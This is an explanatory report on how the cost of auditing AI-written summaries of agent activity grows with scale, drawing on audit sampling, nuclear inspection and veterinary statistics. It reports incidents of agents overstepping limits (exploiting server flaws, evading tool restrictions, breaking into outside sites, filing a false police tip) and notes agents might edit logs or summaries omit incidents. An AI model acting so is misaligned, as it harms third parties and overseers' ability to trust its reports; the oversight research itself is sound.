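# How the cost of checking AI accounts of large agent systems grows with scale

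## What has to be checked in an AI account of agent activity?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by itself. It runs commands, edits files, browses and sends messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Organisations now run so many agents that no one can follow everything they do. People learn about the work from a summary, often written by another AI. The summary may contain false statements or leave out something the reader needed to know, and the text may give no sign of the omission. Ruling out both faults requires access to the agents' logs, along with human time and computing in amounts that depend on how much the agents did.

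The wider subject is monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a language model to review what agents do is now common, and that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening.

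Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures for one large deployment. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and its monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A second layer of monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts (logs of individual agent runs) a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go on to a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per thousand. Combined with the weekly count, that implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which at most about one in a million reaches a person by this route. Outside the company, Anthropic's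 coding agent Claude Code was making 2.6 million public code commits a week on GitHub by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### From action to account

An *action* is one step an agent takes, such as a command, a message or a file edit. Software stores each action in a log, called the *record*. An AI reads the record and writes an *account* of it for a person to read. The account consists of *claims*, single statements that someone could check. An account ought to report every *incident*, which here means an action that went outside the agent's task. An *omission* is an incident that is in the record but missing from the account.

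Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four quite different kinds of real incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-fetching tool.

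Records of agent activity are large. According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a record may contain the model's instructions, its replies and written reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' outputs, and metadata such as times and error codes. A large record does not fit into a language model's input all at once, so the AI that writes the account has to condense it in stages. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for agents that operate a computer. The model reduced each interaction, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, to a few hundred tokens, then combined hundreds of these summaries into one report on the overall pattern of use.

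Something can go wrong at every step. The logs may omit an action entirely. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents sign up new clients, where logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractically expensive and the data are held by several parties who do not share them. Gaps can also arise later, when analysts tidy the logs. Dubois and colleagues describe dropping incomplete runs as one preparatory step, which makes sense for a study of test scores. In a search for incidents, it would remove every run that broke off halfway, and those runs are important to check.

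A record can also change after the fact. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity academic at Monash University, says current monitoring is likely to miss behaviours such as an agent editing its own activity logs. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, from the US regulator of company auditors, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through someone else. By that ranking, a log that the agents can edit is weak evidence, and an AI's account of that log is weaker still.

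The AI that reads the record may also fail to recognise an incident. Automated searches can miss even plain patterns. Dubois and colleagues looked for transcripts in which a model had refused its task by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but when they read the transcripts, they found that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. The AI may also never be shown the relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns cases in which Claude got into real outside systems during tests of its hacking skills. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three such cases, but the AI-driven search it relied on missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic found that set in August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

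The AI may also recognise an incident and still leave it out, even without bad intent. The model in the system of Sumers and colleagues cites *representative* interactions in its report, so the design may lead it to omit a case that resembles one already cited. The incident would also be missing if the model were hiding it or had never noticed it, and a person who has only the account cannot tell which of these happened.

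The remaining fault is a false claim, where the account describes an action that no agent took or gets a count wrong.

### Three measures and two directions of checking

These faults lower different quantities, and a small invented case keeps them apart. An agent has the job of tidying a shared folder and takes 50 actions. Logging was off during two of them, so the record holds 48. *Record coverage*, the share of what the agents did that the record contains, is 96%. The account of this work contains ten claims, and nine of them match the record. *Accuracy*, the share of claims that the record bears out, is 90%. Four of the 48 recorded actions were incidents: the agent opened a payroll file, changed a colleague's password, switched off a backup and emailed a document to an outside address. The account mentions the first three. *Completeness*, the share of the incidents in the record that the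 account mentions, is therefore 75%. (Researchers in information retrieval call this recall.)

Suppose one of the two unlogged actions was also an incident. Completeness is still 75%, because it compares the account only with the record. An account can be fully accurate and, by this measure, fully complete, but still omit the worst thing the agent did.

The two ways of checking run in opposite directions. *Vouching* tests accuracy by starting from a claim in the account and going back to the record. To check a claim that the agent deleted twelve duplicate files, the checker finds the delete commands in the record and counts them. *Tracing* tests completeness by starting from a source item and going forward to whatever ought to contain it. For example, the checker takes the outgoing email from the record and looks for it in the account. The checker can also use tracing to test record coverage,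 by taking each message on the mail server's own list of sent messages and looking for it in the agent's log.

Terminology varies. *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a US Government Accountability Office guide for auditors who work with other organisations' data, uses "tracing" for both directions. The purpose of each direction is still the same. Auditors trace from source documents to the database to check for missing entries, and from the database back to the documents to check for wrong ones. The guide also advises auditors to consider whether anyone could have altered the source documents, a precaution that matters for agents.

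Published quality scores for AI summaries do not always measure these quantities. Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, with the original interactions and rate accuracy and completeness separately. The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether a user was doing harm. But the 98% is a share of all summaries, and most summaries cover interactions without incidents. If the incidents are concentrated in the other 2%, an account built on these summaries could omit most of them.

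### Complete by what standard?

An account is meant to leave things out, because one that included everything would just repeat the record, and nobody could read it. Whether an account is complete therefore depends on a stated standard of what matters. Auditors call this standard materiality. Roughly, an error or omission is material if it would change the judgement of a reasonable person who relies on the document. GAO applies a similar test to data, accepting errors if a reasonable person who knew of them would not doubt the finding based on the data.

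In financial statements the standard often starts from a sum of money, but it is harder to set for text. Under guidance from the Center for Audit Quality in the United States (CAQ, 2019), auditors consider the risk of omitted disclosures as well as inaccurate ones, and give particular weight to qualitative considerations where a disclosure is mostly narrative. An account of agents' work is nearly all narrative. One look into a payroll file may matter more than ten thousand pointless web searches, and a count of actions would not show this.

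Anthropic's own publications show how much the findings of a check depend on the standard for what counts. After the missed fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases "of similar or worse severity". A month later it published the four kinds of unintended action listed above, which it considered significantly less severe. It found such cases in a review of old transcripts, which it began after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The two statements are compatible only because the earlier one included a severity threshold, and people will disagree about that threshold. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* recounts one of the October cases, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, under instructions to perform example tasks on random web pages, sent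 a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police's site for unsolved cases. The police had flagged the tip as spam, but a detective might well consider it severe enough to meet the earlier threshold.

The line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour can be vague even inside one organisation. Arora complains in The Indian Express that many organisations deploy agents without specifying what they may and may not do, so monitoring has to rely on an unwritten sense of good behaviour. A standard can also be applied to the wrong unit of activity. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers through many clicks on web pages. Each click looks like ordinary website testing and only the total is an incident, so a standard that applies to single actions would pass every click.

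### Human time, computing and access

Checking an account takes human time and, if machines do some of the reading, computing, and one cannot freely replace the other. Inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web, human review of code has become the constraint as Claude writes more of it. OpenAI's review of its agents' activity, meant to find out how far they had got into government and other websites, reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, though The Indian Express does not say how that sum is split between machines and staff. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an Anthropic finding that live monitoring, with classifiers that screen a model's output as it appears, can raise the cost of running the model by over 20%.

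A reviewer also needs access to the record, which money alone does not buy. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the text of Anthropic's report. A reviewer with only that text can test the reasoning, but cannot check the report's claims against the record (vouching) or check whether the report includes what the record shows (tracing). The evaluators had much fuller access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out two weeks later. Anthropic let them publish their highest-level conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers mostly have to take METR's word.

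### A million actions and two hundred claims

In a hypothetical case, a company's agents have finished some work, the record of that work is complete and unaltered, and an AI has written an account of it.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions in the record | 1,000,000 |
| Incidents among them, each a single action | 100 |
| Claims in the account | 200 |
| Claims that report one incident each | 90 |
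| Incidents omitted | 10 |
| General statement added to the account | "Fewer than 1% of actions were incidents" |
| Time for one human check | 5 minutes |

This is a small job by 2026 standards. If each decision in Anthropic's August figures is roughly one action, the company's agents take a million actions in about 45 minutes. The incident rate, one in 10,000, is higher than the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocked decisions, one in 47,000 according to Mint, but blocked decisions and incidents are not quite the same thing.

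The account reports 90 of the 100 incidents in the record, so its completeness is 90%. The general statement is true but gives almost no reassurance, because it would still be true if the record contained 9,999 incidents and the account omitted 9,909 of them. Checking all 200 claims at five minutes each takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days. Checking every action in the record at the same pace would take about 83,000 hours, or around 42 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

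The recipient of the account can see the 200 claims, the 90 incidents and the size of the record, but does not know the figures of 100 and 10. A completeness check has to determine those two figures or at least bound them.

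## How many records must a sample contain?

Reading all one million actions would take one person about 42 years, so a checker will normally read a random sample and use it to draw conclusions about the rest. The sample size depends mostly on what the checker wants to establish. Twenty-five hours of reading can support the conclusion that incidents are rare, but establishing that the account omitted none of them may take decades.

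### Bounding a rate

Suppose that a share p of the actions in the record are incidents. An action drawn at random is then an ordinary one with probability 1 − p, and n random actions are all ordinary with probability (1 − p)^n. If a checker reads n actions and finds no incident, a small p explains that result well and a large p explains it badly. By convention the checker rules out every p that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the *95% upper bound*, and it solves the equation

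(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this shortcut, called the *rule of three*, in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can claim only that its risk is probably below 3%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for samples of more than 30.

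The account in the million-action case includes the general statement that fewer than 1% of actions were incidents. Supporting that statement requires 299 random checks that find no incidents, which take about 25 hours at five minutes each. The calculation doesn't use the size of the record, so 299 checks would also support the same statement about a billion actions.

Company auditors use the same arithmetic. In an example in PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, an auditor tolerates departures from a control procedure in 5% of cases. If 60 items show no departure, the auditor may accept the result, which matches the bound of 3/60, or 5%. One departure in n checks would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and two would raise it to 6.3/n. Two departures in 60 are therefore compatible with a true rate above 10%, and PCAOB says the auditor may then judge the risk of accepting the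 result too high. Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra checks by comparison. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean checks at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%.

A sample of 299 is still a poor test of the account, because 97% of such samples would contain none of the 100 incidents in the example. The checker will very probably confirm the 1% statement and learn nothing about the ten incidents that the account omitted.

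### Catching at least one incident

A reader worried about a payroll file wants to know whether an agent opened it, rather than what percentage of actions did so. If d of the N actions are such incidents, the sample must be large enough to include at least one of them.

A random sample of n actions includes any particular action with probability n/N, and misses it with probability 1 − n/N. The chance of missing all d incidents is then roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

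n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/d))

The result is slightly too large because it treats the incidents as if they were missed independently. In a sample of fixed size, missing one incident makes missing another slightly less likely. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the exact probability, but the difference is negligible when d is a small part of N.

Nuclear inspectors have used this formula for decades. Someone who wants to divert a dangerous amount of uranium from a plant has to falsify the records of at least a certain number of containers, and inspectors want a good chance of measuring one of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards manual (IAEA, 1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers of 20 kg each. Diverting 1,500 kg means falsifying the records of 75 containers, and inspecting 470 containers gives a 95% chance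 of finding at least one of those. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the agency's sample-size formula as an approximation to the exact probability of finding at least one falsified container.

For a record of a million actions, the formula gives these figures, with 2,000 working hours to a year:

| Incidents in the record | Share of all actions | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Time at 5 minutes each |
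|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 950,000 | 40 years |
| 10 | 0.001% | 259,000 | 11 years |
| 100 | 0.01% | 29,500 | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 1% | 300 | 25 hours |

The bottom row again follows the rule of three. When d is not very small, 1 − 0.05^(1/d) is close to 3/d, so the sample is about 3N/d. If the checker sets d as a fixed share of the record, d grows in proportion to N and the sample size stays roughly constant. If d is a fixed number of incidents, the sample size grows in proportion to N. For example, a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 incidents among a billion actions would take 29.5 million checks.

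In its audit standards, the PCAOB tells auditors that the number of items in a population has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. This holds when the tolerable error is a rate, or a sum that grows with the accounts. It could mislead someone checking agents, because it fails when ten incidents would be too many regardless of how many actions the agents took.

In the running example, the row for ten incidents applies because the account already reports 90 of the 100. A checker who draws one of those 90 and traces it forward will find it in the account, so only the other ten can reveal that the account is incomplete. The checker needs about 259,000 checks, or 11 years, for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. Finding all ten with the same confidence would take about 995,000 checks, nearly the whole record.

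Sampling saves little time on the 200 claims because there are so few of them. If two are false, the checker must check 155 at random to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, and checking the remaining 45 would add less than four hours. The checker may as well check all 200 and avoid sampling error.

### What auditors settle before they sample

The formulas do not determine how many incidents are too many or how large a risk of missing them is acceptable. Auditing standards require the auditor to decide both in advance. The PCAOB calls the first *tolerable misstatement*, the largest monetary error that an account balance may contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. The second is the *risk of incorrect acceptance*, the risk that a sample supports a balance that is in fact materially wrong. Auditors worry less about the opposite risk, rejecting a sound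 balance, because that mistake leads to more work, which usually corrects it, whereas a wrong acceptance may end the inquiry.

The auditor can also use other evidence to justify a smaller sample. The PCAOB's standard includes a simple model that multiplies four probabilities: that an error is present, that the company's controls fail to stop it, that the auditor's other tests miss it, and that the detailed sample misses it too. The product should stay below, say, 5%. An auditor who assumes that an error is present, but thinks that controls stop half of all errors and other tests catch 70% of the rest, can accept a 33% risk that the sample misses it. For the 1% bound, this would cut the sample from 299 checks to about 110. A company with working monitors on its agents might justify a similar reduction. But it would have to defend its estimates, and being too optimistic about the monitors would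 shrink the sample when it should be large.

The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), the British edition of the international standard, contains two rules that would carry over well to checking agents. If an auditor cannot examine a sampled item, for instance because someone has lost the document, and no alternative test is suitable, the auditor must count it as a deviation. A checker of agents who followed this rule would count an unreadable log entry as an incident until other evidence showed that it wasn't one. The second rule lets an auditor dismiss a finding as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the case is not typical. When several deviations share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may examine every item with that feature.

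Both standards allow auditors to test some items more heavily than others. An auditor can examine every item for which no sampling risk is acceptable, then divide the rest into groups of similar items, or *strata*, and sample each group separately. When items within a group are similar, a smaller total sample gives the same precision, but each result applies only to its own group. FRC gives the example of a balance where 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. A clean sample from those items supports a conclusion about only that 90%.

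In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor treats every pound in the balance as a separate unit, draws pounds at random, and examines the invoice or account each pound belongs to. An invoice for £10,000 is therefore a hundred times as likely to be examined as one for £100.

Agents' actions have no price, but a checker could weight them by the damage each kind of action could do. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions could delete data or send it outside the company, and each gets a weight of 100, while the other 990,000 get a weight of 1. About half of all draws will then land on the powerful actions, although they make up 1% of the record. If 299 weighted draws find no incidents, incidents carry less than 1% of the total weight, so at most 199 of the powerful actions could be incidents. An unweighted sample of the same size could not have ruled out 9,000 incidents among the powerful actions.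 But weighting raises the limit on incidents among the ordinary actions from about 10,000 to about 19,900. The weights also have to be right, because a dangerous action that looks trivial, like a large debt booked at a few pounds, gets a low weight and will rarely be drawn.

The IAEA's method has much the same effect. In its example plant, one group has 12,000 containers of 20 kg each and another has 47,760 of 5 kg each. The two groups hold nearly the same total amount of uranium and get nearly the same number of inspections, 470 and 475. Taking a little from several groups doesn't help a thief either. The IAEA considers a diversion spread over five of the plant's seven groups. The inspectors have at least a 30% chance of missing it in each group, but only a 4.4% chance of missing it in all five.

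### Sampling where the checker is suspicious

Weights based on possible damage don't account for signs that something has gone wrong, which are plentiful in agent logs. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that produced tool errors, came close to a length limit, or succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and at cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also advise sampling rare but critical categories at a higher rate than their share of the data.

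How much this helps depends on whether the hints point to the incidents. Suppose the checker has time for 3,000 checks, or 250 hours, and considers 20,000 of the million actions suspicious. The table shows the chance of catching at least one of the ten omitted incidents.

| Where the ten omitted incidents are | 3,000 checks spread over the whole record | 3,000 checks on suspicious actions | 2,000 on suspicious actions, 1,000 on the rest |
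|---|---|---|---|
| All among the suspicious actions | 3% | 80% | 65% |
| Five among them, five elsewhere | 3% | 56% | 41% |
| None among them | 3% | 0% | 1% |

At this budget, random sampling is so unlikely to find anything that the checker loses very little by checking suspicious actions instead. If the suspicions are good, reaching the full 95% takes about 5,200 checks, or 430 hours, instead of 11 years. If they are bad, the loss is mostly in what a clean result shows. After 3,000 clean random checks, the checker can state that fewer than 0.1% of all actions were incidents. The same number of clean checks on suspicious actions supports a conclusion only about those 20,000 actions, not the other 980,000. It would be a serious mistake, and an easy one, to report that conclusion as if it covered all actions.

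Animal-health inspectors often start with the herds most likely to be infected, and they have formulas for converting such a targeted sample into a statement about the whole population. Stevenson (2021) explains in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* that the calculation needs the relative risk of each group, such as how many times more likely infection is in a suspicious herd than in an ordinary one. If the true ratio is lower than the inspector assumed, the stated assurance is too high. A mixed plan like the one in the last column gives up some detection but keeps a small random sample of the unsuspicious actions, which could show that the suspicions were wrong.

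Choosing records by suspicion is least reliable against an opponent who knows what the inspector suspects. The theory of *inspection games* treats the inspector and the violator as players who each choose a strategy based on what the other might do. The violator puts the violations where the inspector is least likely to look, and the inspector picks the plan whose worst case is least bad. That plan has to be random in its details, because a violator can avoid any fixed pattern, and it has to cover every area well enough that the violator can't safely put all the violations in one place. For the IAEA's example plant, the game's solution gave sample sizes of 479 for the largest containers and 477 for the next group, close to the 470 and 475 given by the ordinary detection formula. The ordinary random sample was therefore close to the best defence, provided the inspectors covered every group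 and nobody could predict the draw.

### Actions from the same run

So far the checker has drawn single actions at random from the whole record. The arithmetic is then valid even if incidents cluster, because the randomness comes from the draw. But to judge one command, the checker has to open the run it came from and work out what the agent was doing, and after that the neighbouring commands take little extra time. Some incidents, like the click farm, are visible only across many actions. Checkers will therefore be inclined to draw runs instead and read each at length.

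Actions from one run resemble one another. They share a task, a set of instructions and often a mistake, so the fiftieth action from a run adds less information than the first. FRC warns auditors against drawing blocks of neighbouring items for this reason. The usual correction is the *design effect*, the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for the resemblance. Stevenson gives it as

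D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

where b is the number of items drawn from each cluster and ρ, the *intracluster correlation*, is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. If members of a cluster are no more alike than strangers, ρ is 0 and D is 1. If they are identical, ρ is 1 and D equals b, so that a whole cluster counts as one observation.

Stevenson's worked example is a survey of donated cooking stoves, with 75 households in each village and a ρ of 0.20, which gives a D of 15.8. About 450 households would be enough if they were chosen independently, but sampling by village requires 96 villages and 7,200 households. If the villages differ in size, the survey needs 115 villages. Agent runs surely differ in length at least as much as villages differ in size.

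Suppose the million actions came from 20,000 runs of 50 actions each, and that ρ is again 0.20. D is then 10.8, and the 299 checks for the 1% bound become about 3,230, or 65 whole runs. Checking 299 scattered actions at five minutes each takes as long as reading 65 runs at 23 minutes each, so reading whole runs is still faster if the checker can read each one in less than 23 minutes. The value of ρ is a guess. Stevenson reports that in veterinary and medical work it typically lies between 0 and 0.05 for non-communicable diseases and rarely exceeds 0.4. One misread instruction can cause an agent to make errors for the rest of its run, so ρ for incidents could well be at the upper end, and the checker would need a pilot sample to estimate it.

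The effect can be much larger when the number of incidents is fixed. A checker who reads whole runs needs to find one that contains an incident, so d in the detection formula becomes the number of such runs. If the 100 incidents are in 100 different runs, the checker has to read 591 runs, which contain about 29,500 actions, the same number as before. If the incidents are in five runs, the checker has to read about 9,000 runs. If a single agent committed all 100 in one run, the checker has to read 19,000 of the 20,000 runs. Sampling single actions at random would take about 29,500 checks in each case, assuming the checker could recognise an incident from one action and a glance at its surroundings.

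### A checker who makes mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that a checker who looks at an incident will recognise it. The PCAOB calls the risk of missing it *nonsampling risk*, and notes that an auditor may examine every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. It assumes in its risk model that good supervision makes this risk negligible, which is optimistic for a tired checker who has read hundreds of logs that week.

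The *detection rate* is the share of incidents in the checked records that the checker flags. If it is 80%, 299 checks are only as effective as about 239 checks with perfect detection, and the rule of three becomes 3/(0.8n). Reaching the same confidence then takes 373 checks. For the ten omitted incidents, the required sample rises from 259,000 to about 324,000. For a single incident, no sample is large enough, because even reading all million actions would give only an 80% chance of finding it. *Review of state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* similarly notes that being certain a livestock population is free of disease would require a perfect test on every animal, and that no perfect test exists.

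A checker can also flag ordinary actions by mistake, and the share it flags is the *false-alarm rate*. At a rate of 1%, a checker who reads 299 ordinary actions will raise about three false alarms, and has only a 5% chance of raising none. If a sample had to contain no flags to pass, a record with nothing wrong in it would usually fail. Cameron and Baldock devised a method for animal testing that allows for both missed infections and false alarms. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade”* gives the equation, which combines the chance of drawing each possible number of infected animals with the chance of each possible pattern of right and wrong test results. The inspector can then set a number of positive results below which the shipment passes.

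Logs allow a simpler method, in which a second person rechecks the three flagged actions in 15 minutes. This removes most false alarms, but it doesn't catch incidents that the first checker missed, because nobody rechecks the unflagged actions.

### Thirty papers from an automated review

Spot-checks in published work tend to be small. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that searches the research literature on how well people and AI work together, reads the papers and extracts their results. Its October 2026 edition contains 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. In this report's terms, the papers are the record and the table of extracted values is the account. To check the account, a separate agent drew 30 papers at random and compared the values field by field. This agent ran on Claude Fable 5.1, which is from a different model family than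 the GPT models that did the extraction. It found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

By the rule of three, finding no errors in a sample of 30 papers bounds the share of papers with a wrong value at about 10%. Adjusting for the total of only 420 papers, as many as 38 could contain errors and a sample of 30 would still have at least a 5% chance of containing none of them.

Thirty papers contain about 140 effects on average, so if errors were independent, the same check would put the bound on faulty effects at 3/140, or about 2%. But effects from one paper are a cluster, since an agent that misreads a table will probably get several values wrong at once. If errors always came in whole papers, the 140 effects would count as 30 and the bound would return to 10%. With a correlation between errors within a paper (ρ) of 0.20, it would be a little under 4%.

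The auditing agent's detection rate is unknown. If it recognised only half of the faulty papers it saw, the bound would be 20%. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors, and that agreement between two agents does not establish accuracy. The researchers also went through 30 papers themselves at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, but they publish no error count.

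The same agent audited an earlier step, the decision on which papers to include, and agreed with the system on 83% of 30 decisions, which leaves five disagreements. In those cases the agent could not get the full text. Under FRC's rule, an auditor would have to test those five another way or count them as deviations.

A tighter bound on the extracted values would require the auditor to read far more papers. If four of the 420 papers (about 1%) were faulty, the auditor would have to check about 220, more than half, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four.

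## Why does checking the stated claims not reveal omissions?

In the million-action case, a checker can verify all 200 claims in about two working days. Even if every claim is true, the account still omits ten incidents, and nothing the checker has read points to them. Verifying the claims more carefully wouldn't help, because an account can be accurate without being complete.

### Two separate properties

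Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, states both properties formally for systems that check the answers of language models. Let P(x) mean that x has the property of interest, and let C be the set of things that the model put forward. Accuracy, which Yin calls correctness, is the condition

for every c in C, P(c)

and completeness is the condition

for every x, if P(x), then x is in C

For an account of agents' work, P(x) can mean that x is an incident in the record, and C is then the set of incidents the account reports. The account is accurate if every incident it reports is in the record, and complete if it reports every incident in the record.

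Neither the accuracy condition nor the completeness condition implies the other. An account that reports no incidents satisfies the accuracy condition because it makes no claims that could be false, but it omits all 100 incidents. An account that lists all million actions as incidents satisfies the completeness condition, although 999,900 of its claims are false.

In one of Yin's experiments, the system answered a maths problem with 2 when the solutions were 0 and 2. A program checked the answer by substituting 2 into the problem, and the answer passed because 2 is a solution. The equation a² = 2a has the same two solutions and shows how one of them can get lost. Dividing both sides by a gives a = 2, but this discards the solution a = 0, because dividing by zero is not allowed. Substituting 2 into the equation gives 4 = 4, which is true but does not show that another solution is missing.

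The checking program only tested the values it received, so it couldn't reject the answer for lacking 0. This wasn't caused by a defect in the program, which had passed all 42 of its own tests. Yin fixed the problem by having a program find all the solutions and compare them with the answer, and the answer 2 then failed. This amounts to doing the original work again, which is practical when a computer can solve the equation outright.

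Yin argues that a checker can establish completeness only for properties that someone has defined formally. A checker could confirm that an account includes every email to an address outside the company, because a program could list those emails from the record, but it could not confirm that the account includes everything important. The distinction doesn't rest on the experiments, which are small. Yin presents it as a matter of definition, long familiar to people who verify software.

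### What a sample of claims can never contain

The *sampling frame* is the list from which a checker draws a sample. A checker who is vouching draws from the 200 claims in the account. With a sample of 20, each claim has a 10% chance of selection, and with a sample of 200, each is certain to be selected. An omitted incident isn't on the list, so its chance is zero in both cases. If the checker draws from the record instead, every incident has a small chance of selection, which grows with the sample size.

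Testing a security system against a list of known attacks has the same limit, because passing the test gives no assurance about attacks missing from the list. Yin cites a gate that lets an agent act only if there is a record of the user's approval. The gate blocked every unauthorised action in its evaluation as long as the records were intact, but when attackers forged 10% of them, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

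Checking the stated claims can still turn up an omission by accident, because the checker opens the run each claim came from and may notice another incident there. If the million actions came from 20,000 runs, the 200 claims lead to at most 200 of those runs, or 1%. If ten omitted incidents were scattered at random, a checker who read all 200 runs in full would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. The chance would be higher if omitted incidents tended to occur in the same runs as reported ones. But reading whole runs is a small search of the record, and it takes much longer than looking up the cited actions.

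If 30 of the 200 claims were wrong, a reader could reasonably suspect that the AI had been just as unreliable in choosing what to report. But finding every claim correct would be only weak evidence that nothing was left out, because an AI that never saw an incident, or was hiding one, could still be right about everything it did report.

### How auditors find unrecorded debts

Company auditors have the same problem with debts, because a company looks healthier when some of its debts are missing from the books. Suppose a company closes its books on 31 December with £2 million of recorded debts to suppliers. A supplier delivered £150,000 worth of steel on 18 December, but the invoice arrived in January and nobody entered the debt in the December ledger.

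The auditor begins with monetary-unit sampling, drawing one recorded pound in every £20,000, for 100 draws in total. For each draw, the auditor checks the invoice to confirm that the debt is real and the amount correct. The steel debt has no pounds in the ledger, so the auditor can't draw it. Drawing one pound in every £10,000 would double the work and still give no chance of finding it. If a clerk had mistakenly entered the debt at only £1,500, the auditor would have had a 7.5% chance of drawing it.

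To find the steel debt, the auditor has to draw from a different list. The PCAOB says this in its standard on audit sampling, and suggests payments made after the year end as one such list. The auditor takes the bank statements for January and February, picks out the large payments and looks up the paperwork for each. One payment, of £150,000 on 20 January, has a delivery note dated 18 December, so the company already owed the money on 31 December. The auditor then checks the year-end ledger and finds that the debt was omitted.

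Later payments can reveal only debts that the company has since paid. To find the others, auditors can ask suppliers for statements of what the company owes them and compare these with the ledger. It makes sense to include suppliers with a small or zero recorded balance, because an unrecorded debt makes a balance look smaller than it is. Auditors can't ask a supplier they have never heard of, but delivery notes from the last days of December may reveal the debt if the warehouse kept them. Auditors will miss a debt only if it is missing from all of these sources.

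An account of incidents is like a list of debts, since the company running the agents usually looks better if the list is short. Agents' actions also leave traces outside both the account and the record, such as cloud-computing bills, password-reset notices and complaints from website owners. For example, the Philadelphia police would have had their copy of the false homicide tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 even if no log or summary had mentioned it.

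### 17 hours and 21,600 hours

An account can cite evidence for a claim about a single action. If the claim is that an agent opened a payroll file at step 31 of run 14,207, the checker can look at that step. No single step can confirm the claim that "there were no other incidents", because that claim covers every other action in the record.

An account may well include the claim that it mentions every incident, and a checker who promised to vouch for every claim would have to vouch for this one too. That requires tracing, which means searching the record for incidents and checking whether the account mentions them.

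At five minutes a check, vouching for the 200 claims takes about 17 hours. By the detection formula given earlier, a random search of the record needs about 259,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten omissions. Those checks would take about 21,600 hours, roughly 1,300 times as long as vouching. Vouching settles whether each of the 200 claims is true, whereas the search would find only two or three of the ten omissions on average, and one time in twenty it would find none.

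Disproving the statement takes comparatively little work, because a single unreported incident is enough. If an outsider can say where that incident is, the checker needs only five minutes to confirm it, so one specific complaint may be more useful than years of random reading.

Computer science has a more extreme version of this asymmetry. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the example of a Boolean circuit, which takes a set of yes-or-no inputs and produces a yes or a no. A computer can check whether proposed inputs produce a yes by running the circuit once. It is harder to check a claim that, with a few inputs fixed, no choice of the others can produce a yes. This problem is *coNP-complete*, which means that a false claim has a short disproof, namely one set of inputs that produces a yes, but nobody knows how to give every true claim a short proof. With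 40 inputs free, trying every combination would take about a trillion runs.

Searching a log for single incidents is much easier than this. The checker needs to read each action only once, so the work grows in proportion to the record, though it is still far too much for a person.
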